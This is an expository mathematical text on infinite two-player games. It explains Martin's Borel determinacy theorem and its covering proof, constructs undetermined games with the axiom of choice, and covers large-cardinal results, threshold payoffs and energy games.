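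When player 2 combines his winning strategies in the first step, he has to select one for each of possibly infinitely many moves. This uses the *axiom of choice*, which states that for any family of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one element from each set. Dijkstra (2021), in *Bepaaldheid van Oneindige Spellen*, proves that the Gale–Stewart theorem requires this axiom if moves may come from any set. In the proof, player 1 names a set from a given family of non-empty sets, player 2 has to answer with an element of it, and he then wins whatever happens. Player 1's objective is empty, and therefore both open and closed, so the theorem applies. Since she can't win, player 2 has a winning strategy. That strategy picks an element from every set she could name, so it gives the function required by the axiom.

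### Why the proof fails for Büchi objectives

The proof uses closedness only in the last step, to show that every play player 1 loses contains a lost history. This can fail in a Büchi game. For example, suppose player 1 owns two states, Rest and Target. From Rest she can stay or move to Target, and from Target the token returns to Rest. She wins if the token visits Target infinitely often.

No history is lost, because from any point she can still visit Target infinitely often. But if she stays in Rest forever, she loses without ever entering a lost history. Avoiding lost histories therefore keeps a win possible but does not guarantee it.

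Reachability games have the same problem, but there the proof can start from the opponent, whose safety objective is closed. In a Büchi game the opponent has a co-Büchi objective, which is generally not closed either. Suppose that player 2 owns both states, can also stay in Target, and wants to visit it only finitely often. He is never in a lost history, because he can always move to Rest and remain there, but he loses if he stays in Target forever.

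Büchi games are determined. In an easy example from Khomskii, the players take turns naming numbers, and player 1 wins if infinitely many 5s appear. Her objective is neither open nor closed, but she can win by naming 5 every time. Philip Wolfe proved in 1955 that a game is determined if its objective is a countable intersection of open sets or a countable union of closed sets. Martin's theorem of 1975 extends this to every Borel objective.

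### A game that nobody can force

Some games with other objectives are undetermined, even if the players only take turns choosing 0 or 1 forever, with player 1 going first. Khomskii's construction for games with natural numbers also works here. It goes through all the strategies and assigns each one a play in which it loses.

A strategy chooses 0 or 1 after each of countably many histories, so each player has as many strategies as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. This number, the cardinality of the continuum, is written *c*. Each strategy also allows *c* plays, because the opponent's moves can form any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

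By the axiom of choice, each player's strategies can be listed so that fewer than *c* strategies come before each one. The list continues past positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, because those are too few for *c* strategies.

At each stage, we take the next strategy of player 1, choose a play that it allows and that has no winner yet, and declare player 2 the winner of that play. We then do the same with the next strategy of player 2, but declare player 1 the winner. If the lists began with these simple strategies, the first two stages could go as follows.

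| Stage | Strategy | Chosen play | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1: always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | player 2 |
| 1 | player 2: copy player 1's last move | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | player 1 |
| 2 | player 1: always 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | player 2 |
| 2 | player 2: do the opposite of player 1's last move | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | player 1 |

The copying strategy also allows the play of all 0s, but that play is already a win for player 2, so the construction must use a different one.

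A free play is always available. Each stage assigns a winner to only two plays, and fewer than *c* stages come before any given stage, so fewer than *c* plays have a winner by then. The next strategy allows *c* plays, so at least one of them is still free. When the lists are finished, player 2 wins all the remaining plays.

Every play now has exactly one winner, but each strategy of either player allows a play that the opponent wins, so neither player has a winning strategy. The lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, as in matching pennies without randomization. The gap in matching pennies comes from simultaneous moves, but here the players take turns and see all earlier moves, so perfect information alone does not guarantee a value.

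Mycielski reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The plays that a strategy allows always form a *perfect* set, which is a non-empty closed set in which every member is a limit of other members. Felix Bernstein proved, in a theorem that also needs the axiom of choice, that the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s can be split into two parts, neither of which contains a perfect set. If each player wins the plays in one part, neither player can force a win.

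An undetermined objective and its complement must both contain uncountably many plays. If player 1's objective contains only countably many plays, player 2 can list them and, on his *i*-th move, choose a digit that differs from the *i*-th play's digit at that point. The resulting play differs from every play on the list, so player 2 wins. By the same argument, player 1 can force a win if player 2 wins only countably many plays.

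### Why the construction gives no explicit example

The construction proves that an undetermined objective exists but does not specify one. The axiom of choice provides the lists but no rule for finding the next strategy, and so no way to tell who wins a given play. Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus conjectured in 1962 that any proof that an undetermined game with moves 0 and 1 exists must use the axiom. Mycielski writes that Martin and John Steel confirmed this in 1989, using additional axioms about very large infinite sets. Without the axiom of choice, set theorists can therefore consistently assume the *axiom of determinacy*, under which every game with natural numbers as moves is determined. Manthe notes that if the players may choose their moves from certain much larger sets, undetermined games exist even without the axiom of choice.

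A different construction might still produce an explicit example of an undetermined game. Khomskii explains that the standard axioms of set theory typically don't decide whether all games in a class of definable objectives beyond the Borel sets are determined. The textbook chapter *Determinacy* presents a further axiom as natural. Under this axiom, every game whose objective is definable from a real number is determined, so anyone who accepts it can't expect to define an undetermined game that way.

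Undetermined games also make it harder to prove determinacy for complicated objectives, because exchanging the players' objectives can turn a determined game into an undetermined one. Suppose that player 1 wins every play that begins with 0. She can then force a win with her first move, whatever the rules are for plays that begin with 1. Now let the players exchange objectives, with player 1 still moving first. She loses if she begins with 0. If she begins with 1, the rest of the play can be an undetermined game in which player 2 moves first, so neither player has a winning strategy. Manthe points out that the union of two determined objectives need not be determined either. Borel sets are built up by complements and countable unions, so a proof for all of them can't assume that these operations preserve determinacy.

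## Martin's theorem: every Borel game is determined

In 1975 Donald Martin proved that a win-or-lose game is determined whenever player 1's objective is a Borel set. The set of available moves can be any size, finite or infinite.

The theorem gives no method for finding a winning strategy. Grigorieff (2012), in *Borel Determinacy*, shows that there may be no such method even for closed games. Stephen Kleene found a tree of finite sequences of numbers that a computer program can recognise and that has an infinite branch, although no program can list the terms of any such branch. Suppose player 1 wins if her moves form an infinite branch of this tree, regardless of player 2's moves. Her objective is closed, and she can win by playing the terms of a branch in order. But no program can play a winning strategy for her, because its moves against an opponent who always plays 0 would list a branch.

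### The levels settled before 1975

After the open and closed sets, each level of the Borel hierarchy contains the countable unions of sets from earlier levels, and the complements of those unions. If *A*₁ is on level 1, *A*₂ on level 2 and so on, their union may be on no finite level, so it belongs to a new level, numbered ω. The numbering continues through all the countable *ordinals*, which extend counting past the finite numbers, and Martin shows in his book that every Borel set appears at one of these levels.

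In the table, the players take turns naming numbers, and the examples are possible objectives for player 1.

| Level | Example | First proof that all games on the level are determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 5 appears | David Gale and Frank Stewart, 1953 |
| 2 | infinitely many 5s appear | Philip Wolfe, 1955 |
| 3 | no number appears infinitely often | Morton Davis, 1964 |
| 4 | when the play is written into a grid with infinitely many endless rows, infinitely many rows contain infinitely many 5s | Jeff Paris, 1972 |
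| all | any Borel set | Donald Martin, 1975 |

Davis's theorem already covers every ω-regular objective, since these are all on the third level or below.

Wolfe's proof shows how the early arguments extended the labelling of finite games. Suppose player 1's objective is a union of closed sets *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃ and so on. A history gets label 0 if she can force the play from there into one particular *C*ᵢ. A remaining history gets label 1 if, for some *i*, she can force the play from there to stay in *C*ᵢ unless it reaches a history with label 0. The labelling continues with 2, 3 and so on, through the infinite ordinals if necessary, until no new history gets a label. Each step reduces to closed games, which are determined by the Gale–Stewart theorem.

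If the starting state has a label, player 1 follows the strategy for that label and switches to the strategy for a smaller label whenever she reaches a history that has one. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so she switches only finitely often, and after the last switch the play stays in one of the closed sets. If the starting state has no label, player 2 can force the play out of *C*₁ without passing through a labelled history. From there he can force it out of *C*₂ in the same way, then out of *C*₃, and so on. The play ends up in none of the sets, so he wins.

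### A second game whose strategies translate back

In 1985 Martin published a shorter proof that uses induction over the levels of the Borel hierarchy to establish a property stronger than determinacy. Determinacy alone is not enough for the induction, because a union of determined objectives can be undetermined.

The idea is to replace the game by a larger one that is easy to decide, and to translate its winning strategies back. A *covering* of a game consists of a second game and two maps:

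- One map turns every history of the second game into a history of the original game with the same number of moves. Usually it just deletes extra information that the players attached to their moves.
- The other map turns every strategy in the second game into a strategy for the same player in the original game. What the new strategy does in the first *n* moves may depend only on what the old one does in the first *n* moves.

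The two maps must satisfy the *lifting condition*. Suppose player 1 translates a strategy σ′ from the second game into a strategy σ for the original game. For every play *x* that can arise when she uses σ, there must be a play *x*′ of the second game that can arise when she uses σ′ and that the first map turns into *x*. The same must hold for player 2.

The lifting condition guarantees that a winning strategy in the second game gives a winning strategy in the original game. Let *A* be player 1's objective in the original game, and let her objective in the second game be the set of plays that the first map sends into *A*. Suppose that σ′ wins the second game, and let *x* be any play of the original game in which she uses σ. By the lifting condition, the first map sends some play *x*′ in which she uses σ′ to *x*. She wins *x*′, so *x* is in *A*. The argument for player 2 is the same.

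A covering *unravels* *A* if her objective in the second game is *clopen*, meaning both closed and open, so that every play is decided after finitely many moves. The Gale–Stewart theorem then gives one player a winning strategy in the second game, and the covering translates it into a winning strategy in the original game. So *A* is determined if some covering unravels it.

### Why an announcement must allow an objection

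It is easy to change a game so that the winner is known early if strategies in the new game need not translate back to the original. Suppose that the players name numbers and player 1 wins if player 2 ever names 5. Player 2 wins by never naming 5. Now let player 1 begin by announcing a finite history that both players must then play out. If she announces "0, 5", player 2 has to name 5 and she wins. Her winning strategy has no counterpart in the original game, where nobody can make him name 5. Grigorieff uses announcements of this kind in a warm-up exercise that makes the objective clopen without translating any strategies. The hard part is to find a game in which player 2 can answer the announcement.

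Martin's covering game for a closed objective *A* differs from the original game in only two moves, which in the simplest version are the first two.

Player 1 makes her ordinary first move and also announces a *quasistrategy*, a rule that permits her one or more moves after every later history. She must follow this rule for the rest of the game.

Player 2 then makes his ordinary move and does one of two things:

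- He names a finite history that her rule permits and after which the play can no longer belong to *A*. Both players must then play out this history.
- He accepts a restriction on himself, in the form of a rule for his own moves, such that every play that obeys both rules belongs to *A*. He then has to keep to his rule.

He can always do one of these. If her rule permits no history of the kind he would have to name, every play it permits belongs to *A*, because *A* is closed. He can then announce a rule that does not restrict his own moves. Either way, it is settled after two moves whether the play will belong to *A*, so the objective has become clopen.

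For example, suppose the players name 0s and 1s, and player 1's objective contains only the play of all 0s. If she plays 0 and announces that she will always play 0, player 2 can either name the history "0, 1", after which she has lost, or accept the rule "always 0" for his own moves. If she had allowed herself every move, he couldn't have accepted any rule, because no rule for his moves would stop her from playing a 1.

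Player 2 may have good reasons to accept, even though the play then belongs to his opponent's objective *A*, because when the induction reaches unions, *A* is just one of the sets from which the real objective is built. The covering must therefore translate all strategies, including those that would be bad if *A* were the objective.

### How the strategies translate

Suppose that player 1 has a strategy σ′ for the covering game and wants to use it in the original one. It gives her a first move, which she makes, and a rule *R*, which she keeps to herself. Player 2 answers with an ordinary move and no announcement, so she has to imagine one for him. To choose it, she asks whether she can force the play out of *A* while obeying *R*. This is an open game for her, so it is determined.

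If she can force the play out of *A*, she does so. Once the play reaches a history *u* that rules out *A*, she imagines that player 2 named *u* at the beginning, and she follows σ′ from then on. If she can't force the play out of *A*, player 2 has a rule that keeps it in *A* against everything *R* permits. She imagines that he accepted this rule, and she follows σ′. If he later breaks it, he moves to a history from which she can force the play out of *A*, and she continues as in the first case.

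If σ′ wins for player 1's objective *A*, then *R* permits no history that rules out *A*, because player 2 could name such a history and win. Player 1 therefore never has to steer away from *A*.

Player 2's translation is similar. He has a strategy τ′ for the covering game and must imagine a rule for player 1. For each rule she could have announced, τ′ prescribes either a history or a restriction in reply. He collects all these histories and determines whether he can force the play to reach one of them.

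If player 2 can force the play to one of the collected histories, he plays until he reaches such a history *u*. There is a rule for which τ′ prescribes naming *u* in reply, so he imagines that player 1 announced that rule, and follows τ′ from then on. If he can't force this, player 1 has a rule that avoids all the collected histories, and he imagines that she announced it. Here τ′ can't prescribe naming a history, because the history would be one that the rule avoids. It must prescribe a restriction, which he obeys for as long as she keeps to the rule. If she breaks the rule, he can force the play to one of the collected histories.

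In every case, the real play matches a play of the covering game in which the player used the original strategy, as the lifting condition requires. Manthe considers this translation the most involved part of the proof.

Martin's book gives a later version of the proof, based on an idea of A. J. C. Hurkens, and *Borel Determinacy* (Buffard, Levrel and Mayo, 2024), an undergraduate project at McGill University, presents it in a short self-contained form. Player 1 announces a set of histories instead of a rule. From the histories at which the play first leaves *A* for good, she picks those from which she claims she could win the game they are really playing. If Player 2 accepts, the play stops as soon as it leaves *A* for good, and her announcement decides who has won. If he challenges one of the histories she claimed, both players must play to it and continue from there. An infinite play belongs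 to *A* exactly if he accepted.

### From closed sets to all Borel sets

A covering that unravels a set also unravels its complement, because the complement of a clopen set is clopen. So the open sets are unravelled too, and it remains only to prove the case of countable unions.

Let *A* be the union of *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃ and so on, each from a lower Borel level than *A*. By the induction hypothesis, the original game *G*₀ has a covering, with game *G*₁, that unravels *B*₁. In *G*₁, the set *B*₂ becomes the set of all plays that translate into plays in *B*₂. This set is on the same Borel level as *B*₂, so *G*₁ has a covering, with game *G*₂, that unravels it. The construction continues in the same way for *B*₃ and the remaining sets.

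This gives an endless chain of games, and the proof needs one more game that covers them all. It constructs this game by choosing coverings that leave longer and longer beginnings of the game unchanged. This is possible because the two special moves in the covering game for a closed set can come after any even number of ordinary moves. So the covering that unravels *B*₂ can leave the first two moves of *G*₁ unchanged, the covering that unravels *B*₃ can leave the first four moves of *G*₂ unchanged, and so on. The first two moves are then the same in *G*₁ and all later games, and the first four are the same in *G*₂ and all later games.

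The *limit* of the chain is the game that agrees with *G*₁ on the first two moves, with *G*₂ on the first four, and so on. Strategies translate from the limit to any game in the chain because the first *n* moves of a translated strategy depend only on the first *n* moves of the original.

In the limit game, the sets *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃ and so on are all clopen, so their union is open, though not necessarily clopen. One more covering, of the kind already constructed for closed and open sets, makes the union clopen. Combining this covering with the limit gives a covering of *G*₀ that unravels *A*. By induction over the levels of the Borel hierarchy, every Borel set can be unravelled, so every Borel game is determined.

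### Why the proof needs such large sets

The covering game has many more possible moves than the original. If the original moves are natural numbers, a rule for player 1 is in effect a set of finite sequences of numbers, and there are as many of these sets as there are real numbers. In general, if the original game has κ possible moves, where κ is infinite, Manthe puts the number in the covering game at 2^κ, the number of subsets of a set of size κ.

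The next covering starts from this larger set and increases its size again. Starting from the natural numbers, the sizes are ℶ₀, ℶ₁ = 2^ℶ₀, ℶ₂ = 2^ℶ₁ and so on (ℶ is the Hebrew letter beth). A limit game includes the moves of every game in the chain, so it can have up to ℶ_ω moves, the smallest size above all of these. The induction over the Borel levels repeats this process, and Manthe notes that it reaches ℶ_α for arbitrarily large countable ordinals α.

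Two axioms of ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, make this possible. The *power set* axiom provides the set of all subsets of any given set, which gives each step. The *replacement* axiom lets us collect an infinite sequence of such steps into one set, from which the next step can start.

Any proof of Martin's theorem must use these huge sets, even though Borel objectives for games with natural numbers don't involve them. Harvey Friedman showed this in 1971, four years before Martin's proof. *Second-order arithmetic* is a theory about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, in which one can also encode real numbers and continuous functions. It can't prove that all games on the fifth Borel level are determined, and higher levels need more and more repetitions of the power set operation. Aguilera and Kouptchinsky (2024), in *The Limits of Determinacy in Higher-Order Arithmetic*,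 call Friedman's result perhaps the earliest in *reverse mathematics*, the study of which axioms a theorem needs.

Martin later sharpened the result to the fourth level. This is the best possible bound, because second-order arithmetic proves determinacy for the third. Antonio Montalbán and Richard Shore studied games between these two levels, whose winning sets are built by taking a set from the third level, removing a second, adding back a third, and so on for *n* sets. Second-order arithmetic proves that these games are determined for each fixed *n*, but larger *n* require stronger axioms within it.

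Aguilera and Kouptchinsky did the same for the higher levels. Proving determinacy at the fourth level requires the set of all sets of natural numbers, the fifth also requires the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. Each level also requires an axiom for separating out definable subsets. This axiom can be slightly weaker than Montalbán and Shore's pattern on the third level suggests, because a proof can use coverings to move between games played with numbers and games played with larger objects.

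Martin's proof uses larger sets of moves than some levels of the Borel hierarchy need. Its first limit game can have ℶ_ω moves, while Wolfe's argument for the second level needs no uncountable sets of moves. But any proof for all Borel sets must repeat the power set operation along every countable ordinal.

### The proof in Lean

Manthe wrote the whole proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and published it in the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* in March 2026. More than half of its roughly 5,000 lines are for Martin's proof rather than the basic definitions. Before this, no one had formalized determinacy in a proof assistant for a class of objectives larger than the closed sets. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, so it supplies the infinite sets that the proof needs.

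The formalization follows Martin's 1985 article closely but changes the induction. To unravel a union, the proof first unravels *B*₁ and then must unravel the translated version of *B*₂ in the new game, so it isn't enough that some covering unravels *B*₂ in the original game. Martin solved this by proving the claim for all games on one Borel level before going to the next. Manthe instead defines an objective as *universally unravelable* if it can be unraveled in the original game and, after translation, in every covering of that game. The closed sets have this property, and complements and countable unions preserve it, so all Borel sets have it. The proof therefore doesn't need to count levels with ordinals. Manthe does not know whether countable unions also preserve ordinary unravelability.

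Some of Manthe's other changes are practical. Martin's limit treats the unchanged beginnings of two games in the chain as identical. In Lean, they are separate objects that correspond one to one, so Manthe instead obtained the limit from general results of category theory. He also attached to every move in the covering game a tree of the moves still permitted, which let him treat player 1's rule, player 2's rule and the named history in the same way.

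### Analytic games

The *analytic* sets are the natural next class after the Borel sets, and they include every Borel set. An objective is analytic if the moves of each play can be read as encoding a tree of finite sequences, with player 1 winning exactly when the tree has an infinite branch. Confirming that she has won requires finding such a branch among uncountably many candidates.

Unravelling can go beyond Borel sets. In 2000, Itay Neeman constructed coverings that unravel analytic sets, using axioms beyond ZFC. Any such proof needs them, because ZFC doesn't prove that all analytic games are determined. Grigorieff argues that unravelling can't go beyond Borel sets, but the argument assumes that the covering game has only countably many moves, and Martin's coverings have more. Under that assumption, if a covering made an objective clopen, both the objective and its complement would be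 images of closed sets under a continuous map, and therefore analytic. Mikhail Suslin proved in 1917 that a set is Borel if it and its complement are both analytic.

In 1970 Martin proved that analytic games are determined if a *measurable cardinal* exists. This is an uncountable size κ such that the subsets of a set of size κ can be divided into "large" and "small" ones. Exactly one of any subset and its complement is large, sets with one element are small, and a union of fewer than κ small sets is small. ZFC can't prove that a measurable cardinal exists, and axioms that assert the existence of such sizes are called *large-cardinal axioms*. Since Borel sets are analytic, the 1970 result also covered Borel games, and in 1975 Martin proved without the extra axiom that these are determined.

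The textbook chapter *Determinacy* presents the 1970 argument, which also uses a second game. In it, player 2 has to prove during play that the tree has no infinite branch. A fixed order on the possible nodes of the tree puts every sequence before the shorter sequences it extends. As nodes appear, he labels them with ordinals below κ, and the labels must increase in this order. Labels along an infinite branch would decrease forever, which is impossible for ordinals, so if he can keep labelling forever, the tree has no infinite branch. He wins the second game exactly if he never gets stuck. This is a closed objective, so the second game is determined.

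If player 2 can win the second game, he wins the original by making the same moves without the labels. If player 1 can win it, her moves may depend on labels that she doesn't see in the original game. The measurable cardinal provides an uncountable set *H* of ordinals such that her strategy makes the same move whichever labels from *H* player 2 has used, so she can follow it without seeing the labels.

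Suppose that she does this and loses. Then the tree has no infinite branch, and he could have labelled all its nodes with ordinals from *H*. The result would be a play of the second game in which she follows her winning strategy and loses, a contradiction.

Martin's argument also works under a somewhat weaker axiom, that every real number *a* has a *sharp*. A sharp is roughly a set of numbers that encodes all the truths about the smallest universe of sets one can build from *a*. Leo Harrington proved in 1978 that analytic determinacy implies this axiom, so the two are equivalent.

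### Projective games and the axiom of determinacy

The *projective* sets are those obtained from Borel sets by repeatedly taking complements and *projections*, where the projection of a relation between plays and infinite sequences is the set of plays related to at least one sequence. Analytic sets are projections of Borel sets. Martin and Steel (1989) proved in *A proof of projective determinacy* that all projective games are determined if there are infinitely many *Woodin cardinals*, which are much stronger than measurable cardinals. For a given number of projections, finitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them are enough. Much of this strength is unavoidable, because if all projective games are determined, then for every *n* there is a model of set theory with *n* Woodin cardinals.

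The axiom of determinacy, which Mycielski and Steinhaus proposed in 1962, extends determinacy to every game with natural numbers as moves. It contradicts the axiom of choice but implies a limited form of it. Let *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃, … be non-empty sets of infinite sequences of numbers. Player 1 names a number *n*, and player 2 wins if his moves spell out a member of *X*ₙ. Player 1 has no winning strategy, because once she has named *n*, player 2 can spell out a member of *X*ₙ. By the axiom, player 2 has a winning strategy, which gives a member of each set.

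The axiom also rules out many irregular sets of real numbers. For instance, let *X* be any set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Player 1 plays a finite, possibly empty block of digits, player 2 adds one digit, and they continue in this way. Player 1 wins if the resulting sequence is in *X*.

If player 1 can force a win, her strategy leads to a different member of *X* for each sequence of digits that player 2 can play, so *X* has as many members as there are real numbers. If player 2 can force a win, *X* is countable. For any member *x* of *X*, there must be a position that agrees with *x* so far and at which his reply will differ from *x* however many of *x*'s next digits she plays. Otherwise she could keep the play on *x* forever and win. This position determines the rest of *x*, because the next digit is the opposite of his reply to the empty block, the digit after that is the opposite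 of his reply to the block containing just that next digit, and so on. Each position therefore determines at most one member of *X*, and there are only countably many positions.

Under the axiom of determinacy, every set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. Every set of real numbers also has a well-defined length (it is Lebesgue measurable), whereas the axiom of choice implies that some sets do not.

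Set theorists who accept choice can still use the axiom of determinacy inside a smaller universe of sets, such as L(ℝ), the smallest one that contains all the real numbers and all the ordinals. If there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them, the axiom of determinacy holds in L(ℝ), by results of Martin, Steel and Hugh Woodin. Woodin also proved that the standard axioms without choice, together with the axiom of determinacy, are consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is consistent.

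## From winning to payoffs: threshold objectives

Martin's theorem is about games that one player wins and the other loses. It also applies to games with payoffs, because every payoff function defines a win-or-lose game for each number, which player 1 wins if the payoff is at least that number.

Conversely, a win-lose game becomes a payoff game when player 1 receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This payoff game has a value exactly when the original game is determined.

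For each number *x*, a payoff function *f* gives a win-or-lose game that player 1 wins if *f* is at least *x*. This winning condition is the *threshold objective* for *x*. In the four-state game, where the payoff is 0 for circling, 1 for ending in C and 2 for ending in D, there are four different threshold objectives.

| Threshold | Player 1 wins if the token | Who can force a win from A |
|---|---|---|
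| *x* ≤ 0 | does anything at all | player 1 |
| 0 < *x* ≤ 1 | ends in C or D | player 1, by moving to C |
| 1 < *x* ≤ 2 | ends in D | player 2, by always going back to A |
| *x* > 2 | (she loses every play) | player 2 |

The winner changes at 1, the value of A.

If *f* takes only the values 0 and 1, every threshold *x* with 0 < *x* ≤ 1 gives back the original objective. For other payoffs, a single threshold discards information. For example, with *x* = 2, ending in C is as bad for player 1 as circling. All the thresholds together preserve *f*, since the payoff of a play is the supremum of the thresholds it meets. But each threshold defines a separate game, and player 1 may need a different strategy for each.

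### The thresholds of the usual payoffs

Bertrand and colleagues call a payoff function *Borel* if the plays with *f* ≥ *x* form a Borel set for every real number *x*. The plays with *f* > *x* then form a Borel set too, since they are the union of the sets where *f* ≥ *x* + 1/*n*, over all positive integers *n*.

Discounted sums are the simplest case. If every weight has absolute value at most *W*, the weights after the first *n* can change the sum by at most λⁿ*W*/(1 − λ). So if a play's sum is below *x*, finitely many moves are enough to establish this, and "at least *x*" is therefore a closed objective.

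An average can recover from any bad start, so its thresholds lie higher in the Borel hierarchy. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, place all the usual thresholds on mean and total payoff on the second or third level. For the threshold 0, the objectives for mean payoff look like this when written out:

| Objective | Condition on the averages | Form |
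|---|---|---|
| lower limit above 0 | for some *m* and *i*, the average is at least 1/*m* after every *j* ≥ *i* moves | countable union of closed sets |
| upper limit at least 0 | for every *m* and *i*, the average is at least −1/*m* after some *j* ≥ *i* moves | countable intersection of open sets |
| lower limit at least 0 | for every *m* there is an *i* such that the average is at least −1/*m* after every *j* ≥ *i* moves | third level |

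Replacing "above" by "at least" can move an objective up a level. The form of the objective also affects how much memory player 1 needs on infinite graphs in which each state has finitely many outgoing arrows. Bose and colleagues report that a positional strategy is enough to keep the lower limit of the averages above 0. To keep the upper limit of the averages at 0 or more, she may need to count the moves, and no finite memory can replace that counter. For the upper limit of the running totals, she may need the counter and one extra bit.

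### Every Borel payoff has a value

Let *L* be the lower value of a state and *U* its upper value, so that *L* ≤ *U*. The position of a threshold *x* relative to these two numbers almost always decides who wins the threshold game:

- If *x* < *L*, player 1 wins, because some strategy of hers has a worst outcome above *x*.
- If *x* > *U*, player 2 wins, because some strategy of his holds every play below *x*.
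- If *L* < *x* < *U*, neither player has a winning strategy. One for player 1 would guarantee her at least *x*, which is more than *L*. One for player 2 would hold her to at most *x*, which is less than *U*.

Suppose *f* is Borel. By Martin's theorem every threshold game is determined, so no real number *x* lies strictly between *L* and *U*. If *L* and *U* were different, there would be such a number, even if *L* = −∞ or *U* = +∞. Therefore *L* = *U*, and the state has a value.

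Suppose that *L* = −∞. Then player 1 can't guarantee any real number *x*, so player 2 wins every threshold game. For each *x* he has a strategy that keeps the payoff below *x*, so *U* ≤ *x* for every *x*, and therefore *U* = −∞. His strategy may depend on *x*, and there may be no single strategy that guarantees a payoff of −∞. Similarly, if *U* = +∞, player 2 can't hold the payoff below any real number, so player 1 wins every threshold game and *L* = +∞.

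Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan state the theorem for bounded payoffs, but the bound only ensures that the value is finite. The proof needs only the threshold games for rational *x* to be determined, because there is a rational number between any two different numbers.

### At the value itself

The three cases above leave out the threshold equal to the value. The threshold game there can be undetermined even if the original game has a value. Take an undetermined objective on sequences of 0s and 1s, such as the one built earlier from lists of strategies. Player 1 first names a whole number *n* ≥ 1, and the players then play the undetermined game. She receives 0 if she wins it and −1/*n* if she loses. By naming a large *n* she can guarantee a payoff as close to 0 as she likes, and no play gives her more than 0, so the value is 0. But neither player has a winning strategy in the undetermined game,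 so player 1 cannot guarantee 0 and player 2 cannot keep her below 0.

If *f* is Borel, this can't happen. Let *v* be the value, and suppose that it is finite. The game with objective *f* ≥ *v* is determined, so there are two possibilities:

- Player 1 has a winning strategy. It guarantees her *v*, so it is optimal.
- Player 2 has a winning strategy. It keeps the payoff strictly below *v* in every play, so it is optimal for him, and player 1 has no optimal strategy.

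At least one player therefore has an optimal strategy. The same argument applied to the objective *f* > *v* shows when player 2 has one. Either player 2 can guarantee a payoff of at most *v*, or player 1 can guarantee one strictly above *v*.

All three combinations occur. In the four-state game both players have optimal strategies. In the loop that player 1 should leave as late as possible, every play has a payoff below the value 1, so player 1 has no optimal strategy. Player 2 never moves, so his only strategy is optimal. Suppose instead that player 2 owns the loop, and the payoff is 1/(*n* + 1) if he leaves after *n* rounds and 1 if he stays forever. The value is 0, but every play has a positive payoff, so only player 1 has an optimal strategy.

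If *f* takes only finitely many values, both players have optimal strategies. If player 2 could keep the payoff strictly below the game's value *v*, he could keep it at or below the next smaller value of *f*, and *v* would not be the game's value. So player 1 can guarantee at least *v*, and by the same reasoning player 2 can keep the payoff at or below *v*.

In this case Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan obtain strategies that are optimal after every history, not only from the start. Player 1 can build one by following an optimal strategy until the value of the current position rises because of a mistake by player 2. She then switches to an optimal strategy for the new position. With finitely many values the value can rise only finitely often, so she eventually keeps to one strategy, which secures the last and highest value. (After a mistake of her own, she starts again in the same way.)

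Any bounded Borel payoff function can be reduced to one with finitely many values by rounding every payoff down to a multiple of ε. Rounding lowers player 1's payoff by less than ε, so a strategy that is optimal after every history in the rounded game is ε-optimal after every history in the original.

When the value is infinite, player 2 may be unable to attain it. *To Reach or not to Reach?* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which player 2 pays the sum of the weights up to the token's first visit to a target, and +∞ if it never gets there. Suppose he owns a state with a loop of weight −1 and an arrow of weight 0 to the target. If he leaves after *n* rounds he pays −*n*, and if he stays forever he pays +∞. The value is −∞, but he can't attain it because he must leave after a finite number of rounds to avoid paying +∞. Brihaye and colleagues show that on finite graphs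 with whole-number weights, both players have optimal strategies if no state has value −∞.

### Energy games

An *energy game* models a resource such as a battery. Each arrow has an integer weight, which is the energy the move adds or, if negative, uses up. Player 1 starts with a credit *c* and wins if *c* plus the running total of the weights never drops below 0.

For a fixed credit *c*, this is a threshold game. Let the payoff be the lowest running total in the play, including the initial 0. Player 1 wins with credit *c* exactly if this payoff is at least −*c*. The objective is closed, so the Gale–Stewart theorem already shows that the game is determined.

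Often the credit is left open, and the question is whether any amount would be enough. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Quantitative Games*, spell out what winning then means:

- Player 1 wins if there is a credit *c* with which she has a winning strategy.
- Player 2 wins if he has a single strategy that beats every credit.

If player 1 can't win with any credit, determinacy for each fixed credit gives player 2 a winning strategy against each credit separately. Player 2 still needs a single strategy that wins against every credit.

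In ordinary energy games on a finite graph, if player 2 can beat each credit, he has a single strategy that beats them all. Let the graph have *n* states and weights of absolute value at most *W*. Whichever player can win can do so with a positional strategy. Suppose a positional strategy of player 2 beats the credit *nW*. It can't allow a cycle with total weight 0 or more, because player 1 could move to that cycle and go round it forever without using up *nW*. So every cycle it allows has a negative total, the running total falls without limit, and the same strategy beats every credit. Player 2 can therefore beat every credit exactly when he can beat *nW*.

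### A fairness rule that breaks determinacy

Anand and colleagues add a *fairness* rule for one of the players. Some of this player's arrows are marked, and if the token visits the start of a marked arrow infinitely often, the player must use that arrow infinitely often or lose. Such rules express assumptions about an environment, for instance that a blocked resource eventually becomes free.

If the rule applies to player 2, an energy game with open credit can be undetermined even with only two states. Player 2 owns the first state. On each turn there, he can stay, which lowers player 1's energy by one unit, or follow a marked arrow of weight 0 to the second state, where the token stays forever without changing the energy.

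Neither player wins from the first state. Player 1 doesn't win because, whatever credit *c* she names, player 2 can beat it by staying for *c* + 1 rounds and then leaving. Player 2 doesn't win either, because each of his strategies fails against some credit. He can't stay forever, since that breaks the rule, and if he leaves after *k* rounds, a credit of *k* is enough for player 1.

The payoff "lowest running total" still has a value there. We set it to +∞ for plays in which player 2 breaks the fairness rule, because he loses those plays whatever the credit. The threshold sets are Borel, so the theorem applies. Player 2 can leave after any number *k* of rounds, which gives a payoff of −*k*, so the value is −∞, and no strategy of his attains it.

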